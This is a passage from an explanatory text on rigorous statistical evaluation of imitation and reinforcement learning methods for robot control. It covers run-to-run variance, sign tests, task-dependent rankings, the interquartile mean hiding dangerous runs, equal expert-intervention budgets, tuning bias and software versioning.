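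Those runs learned by trial and error, which adds randomness that cloning from a fixed dataset doesn't have. Cloned driving networks can still vary a lot. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) identifies high variance as one of the main limits on cloning in CARLA, especially for high-performing models. Cao and Borrelli's racing results also suggest differences between runs. Five of the seven violations by their best method came from one of its six networks. If all six were equally safe, the chance that one of them would have five or more of the violations would be about 1%.

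The spread that papers report between runs is not the same as s, because it also includes chance variation from the test episodes. A researcher can estimate s by subtracting that part:

s² ≈ (reported standard deviation)² − p(1 − p) / n

In MetaDrive, Cai and colleagues report a success rate of 82% for AIM, with a standard deviation of 6 points over five runs of 50 episodes. Chance alone would give 5.4 points, which leaves about 2.5 for s. For ThriftyDAgger, the reported standard deviation is 3 points, less than half the 7 expected from chance, so the formula has no solution. Five runs are too few to estimate s well, but they are enough to show that AIM did better than the other methods in this setting, since its lead of 20 points is about five standard errors.

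### Winning two tasks out of two

Cai and colleagues also tested AIM in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent has to open doors to reach a goal. AIM's learner succeeded in 63% of episodes, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger, the next best method. AIM did best on both tasks, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems.

A *sign test* makes this precise. If two methods were equally good overall, each would have a 50% chance of winning any given task. The chance that one of them wins all m tasks is

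p = 2 × (1/2)^m

where the factor of 2 is there because either method could be the winner.

| Tasks won | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.03 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.07 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.04 |

The DropoutDAgger study used two tasks. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win on both tasks half the time. The same method would have to win six out of six for a sign test to give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The sign test ignores the size of each win, but using the sizes hardly helps with two tasks. A 95% confidence interval for the average advantage would have to extend 12.7 standard errors on either side, because the spread between tasks is estimated from only two numbers.

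Even six wins are weaker evidence if the authors chose the tasks. The test assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from the tasks the claim is about, but nobody has a list of all locomotion tasks to draw from. Authors tend to use popular tasks that already work with their code. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D are also so similar, with planar bodies, the same physics engine and similar rewards, that a win on one makes a win on the next more likely. Selective reporting would be worse, because an author who tried 12 tasks with two equally good methods would have a 61% chance of at least six wins to report.

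Researchers can sample tasks at random within a narrower family. For example, they can generate thousands of roads in MetaDrive, or randomly vary a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. The claim would then cover that family.

### Rankings that change with the task

Henderson and colleagues' results for four reinforcement-learning algorithms show how misleading a single task can be. Each number is an average return over five runs. Swimmer is a jointed body that moves through a water-like fluid.

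| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2D | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

DDPG was best on HalfCheetah and worst on the other three tasks, while TRPO was the reverse. The confidence intervals for these two algorithms don't overlap on any of the four tasks, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. Henderson and colleagues attribute it to HalfCheetah's stable dynamics, since the random actions that DDPG tries during training can cause sudden failures in a less stable body. They also saw that DDPG's hopper had learned only to survive until the time limit. DDPG might therefore have ranked much higher on Hopper in a comparison based on falls than it did in the one based on return.

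Rankings can differ even between two versions of the same robot. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared Gym's Hopper with the one in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks, running each algorithm with 30 seeds. The DeepMind hopper has one more joint, its reward per step always lies between 0 and 1, and its episodes continue after a fall. On Gym's version, MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of how the robot moves, did at least as well as SAC, which learns no such model. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward.

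Early termination explains only part of this. When Voelcker and colleagues turned it off in Gym, MBPO did badly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. All the algorithms used settings from Gym studies, which may have hurt their performance elsewhere, though moderately retuning MBPO and ALM didn't help. Learning a model can still work on the DeepMind hopper, where TD-MPC2, a newer method of that type, does well.

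Imitation learners may be less sensitive to such changes because they learn how to hop from the expert rather than having to discover it from the reward. But testing an imitation method only on Gym's Hopper provides little basis for a claim about one-legged robots, let alone legged robots in general.

### Claims about a fixed list of tasks

A claim about a few named tasks doesn't need a random sample of tasks. For example, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* compares two robot-control networks, Octo-Small and Octo-Base, on three simulated manipulation tasks, using a test that allows early stopping.

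| Task | Octo-Base succeeds | Octo-Small succeeds | Trials per network before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% | 38.6% | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40.0% | 56.4% | 131 |
| Stack a cube | 0% | 3.0% | 225 |

The three comparisons took a total of 392 trials per network, while a fixed plan of 500 per task would have taken 1,500. Each comparison had at most a 1% chance of wrongly declaring Octo-Small better. The paper adds these chances to get a 3% error limit for the claim that Octo-Small is better on all three tasks, but the limit could be 1%. If the claim is wrong, Octo-Small isn't better on at least one task, and the test on that task had at most a 1% chance of declaring it better.

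Researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons if they test many tasks and highlight the ones their method wins. With ten independent tasks and a 5% error rate on each, a method that is no better than its rival has about a 40% chance of at least one false win.

Policies with similar success rates take far more trials to tell apart. On a physical robot, two policies with success rates of 68% and 76% could not be separated after 100 trials each, and *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* estimates that separating them would take a budget of about 500. Evaluators can't solve this by repeating an ordinary fixed-size test after every new trial, because in the paper's simulations that practice too often found a difference between equally good policies. The paper's own method avoids this problem and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. But it compares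 two trained networks, so comparing the training methods still requires repeating the training.

### Averages that leave out the failures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) argues that studies with only a few runs per task should report intervals instead of single averages. In its case study of an Atari benchmark, averages alone led to substantially different conclusions from a fuller analysis. It also recommends the *interquartile mean*, which gives a more precise result from a handful of runs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) explains that this is the average of the middle 50% of runs across all seeds and tasks, so a single outlier has little effect on it.

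The interval is good practice for safety too, but the interquartile mean can hide exactly what a safety study is looking for. Suppose two methods each produce eight networks with these failure rates:

- Method A: 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%
- Method B: 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 30%, 46%

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 10% |
| Interquartile mean | 2% | 1% |
| Worst network | 3% | 46% |
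| Networks that fail in more than 5% of episodes | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Method B fails five times as often on average but looks twice as safe by the interquartile mean, which discards its two dangerous networks. Pooling scores over tasks can remove a whole task in the same way. With six tasks and four runs of each, the interquartile mean drops the six worst of the 24 scores, which could include every run on the humanoid. If single episodes are scored 0 or 1, the interquartile mean gives a failure rate of zero for any policy that fails in less than a quarter of them.

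The ordinary mean is the better summary for someone who will train once and use the result. A developer who can train eight networks, test them all thoroughly and discard the bad ones might reasonably prefer method B. That developer would need to retest the chosen network on new episodes, since its first result was partly luck.

Other measures from the same literature include the bad runs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* describes the *optimality gap* as the share of runs that miss a minimum score, which corresponds to the last row of the table. A *performance profile* shows that share for every possible minimum. In the example, six of A's networks and two of B's fail in more than 1% of episodes, but none of A's and two of B's fail in more than 5%. The two profiles cross, so which method is safer depends on the failure rate the user can accept.

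### Equal budgets for methods that share control

A gate that calls the expert more often usually has fewer failures, even if its timing is poor. A fair comparison therefore has to equalise the expert's involvement, which can be measured in several ways. In MetaDrive, Cai and colleagues set a budget that equalised only the expert's attention. PVP, in the table, is another method in which the supervisor decides when to step in.

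| Method | Expert's actions | Total steps | Intervention rate | Learner's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 45% | 61% |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 19% | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 55% | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 21% | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 24% | 82% |

AIM is clearly the best method when judged by how much attention it needs from the expert. PVP does very well for the number of expert actions it used, reaching 62% with about a fifth as many as AIM. The table doesn't show how AIM would do with 400 expert actions, or PVP with 1,900.

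The best unit for measuring a budget depends on which resource is scarce. If a human has to watch the robot, the human's attention is a sensible unit. If the expert is an optimiser that takes a minute to compute each action, the number of labels is better. If every step wears out a physical robot, the total number of steps matters most. A study can report all three with little extra work.

A single operating point is also not enough, because most gates have a threshold that trades expert time against failures. Here are invented results for two gates, each tested at four thresholds:

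| Expert's share of steps | Failures with gate A | Failures with gate B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

A paper that compared gate A at 30% with gate B at 10% would find A three times as safe, while one that compared A at 10% with B at 20% would find B safer. The full curves show that B is better when the expert has little time and A is better when the expert can take over more often. EnsembleDAgger's trade-off curves were a good step towards comparing whole curves, though they measured return instead of failures.

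DAgger's random switching between expert and learner is a useful control for testing a gate, the rule that decides when the expert takes over. If the expert takes over at random in 20% of steps and the system fails no more often than with a gate that intervenes at the same rate, the gate's timing is no better than random.

### Tuning and software versions

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally safe methods look safer. Suppose every setting of both methods has a true failure probability of 10%, and a researcher tests each setting for 50 episodes and reports the best result for each method. If the researcher tries 30 settings of the first method and three of the second, the best result will typically be 1 failure (2%) for the first and 3 failures (6%) for the second.

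Retesting the chosen settings on new episodes would show that both methods fail about 10% of the time. It wouldn't remove a real advantage that one method gained from more careful tuning, so the researcher should also give each method the same number of trials or the same amount of compute. Tuning methods equally is harder when one has more settings. DropoutDAgger has three (the radius, the required share of actions and the dropout probability), while the discrepancy rule that Menda and colleagues compared it with has one. Trying five values of each setting would mean testing 125 combinations for DropoutDAgger and five for the discrepancy rule.

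Giving every method identical settings can also make a comparison misleading. When Henderson and colleagues replaced PPO's small policy network with a larger one, its average return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. The same change raised the return of TRPO's original code from 2,674 to 2,980. Comparing the two only with the larger network would have made PPO look unable to learn the task. Henderson and colleagues advise researchers to tune each baseline until it at least matches its originally published performance.

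The researcher should fix thresholds before the final test, though a threshold can adapt during training if the rule for setting it is fixed. AIM recalculates its threshold so that 5% of the learner's recorded actions score above it, but the expert controlled 24% of steps, partly because it keeps control until the two policies agree again. The researcher therefore has to report the expert's measured share of steps as well as the threshold setting.

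Software can matter as much as the method. With the same settings on HalfCheetah, Henderson and colleagues got average returns of 1,939 from TRPO's original code, 834 from the rllab library's version and 205 from OpenAI's version. Menda and colleagues trained their HalfCheetah expert with rllab, so other code might have given them quite a different expert to imitate. Their two papers both use a task called HalfCheetah-v1, but the observation has 20 numbers in the 2017 paper and 18 in the 2018 one, while Gymnasium's current version has 17.

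A study should state the exact versions of the simulator, the task and the learning code, and rerun older methods in the same versions instead of copying their published scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends saving enough information to rerun every seed. One tool for this is a configuration hash, a short code that is computed from all the settings and changes if any of them does. Even then, two runs on a graphics processor may not match exactly, because the option that makes calculations repeatable doesn't cover every operation. It is more important that other researchers can trace each result and that the conclusion doesn't depend on one seed.

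### What simple tasks can support

Researchers often defend small tasks by saying they make a mechanism visible. Menda and colleagues chose the pendulum because they could map where each rule let the learner act. They also gave both rules the same starting position in each round, so that differences in the maps came from the rules.

This is a good defence for some claims. One task is enough to refute a universal statement. The pendulum is a counterexample to "a state is safe whenever the learner agrees with the expert", however many other robots the statement holds for. A simple task can also show that a mechanism exists, in this case that two policies can agree by chance in a region without training data.

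Testing on one task is also enough if it is the task the user cares about. Voelcker and colleagues distinguish a benchmark, which represents a wider class of problems, from an engineer's simulator of one particular robot. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the method works on other robots, but does need to check the simulator against the real robot.

A simple task can suggest where a method should fail, but it can't show how common the underlying mechanism is or that the method will usually be safer. Doubt, for example, depends on disagreement within the ensemble, so it should do badly wherever all the networks make the same mistake, as they did on Ahmed and Begum's robot arm. Before relying on doubt in a new task, a researcher can collect a few hundred states that led to failures and check whether the networks disagree more there than elsewhere.
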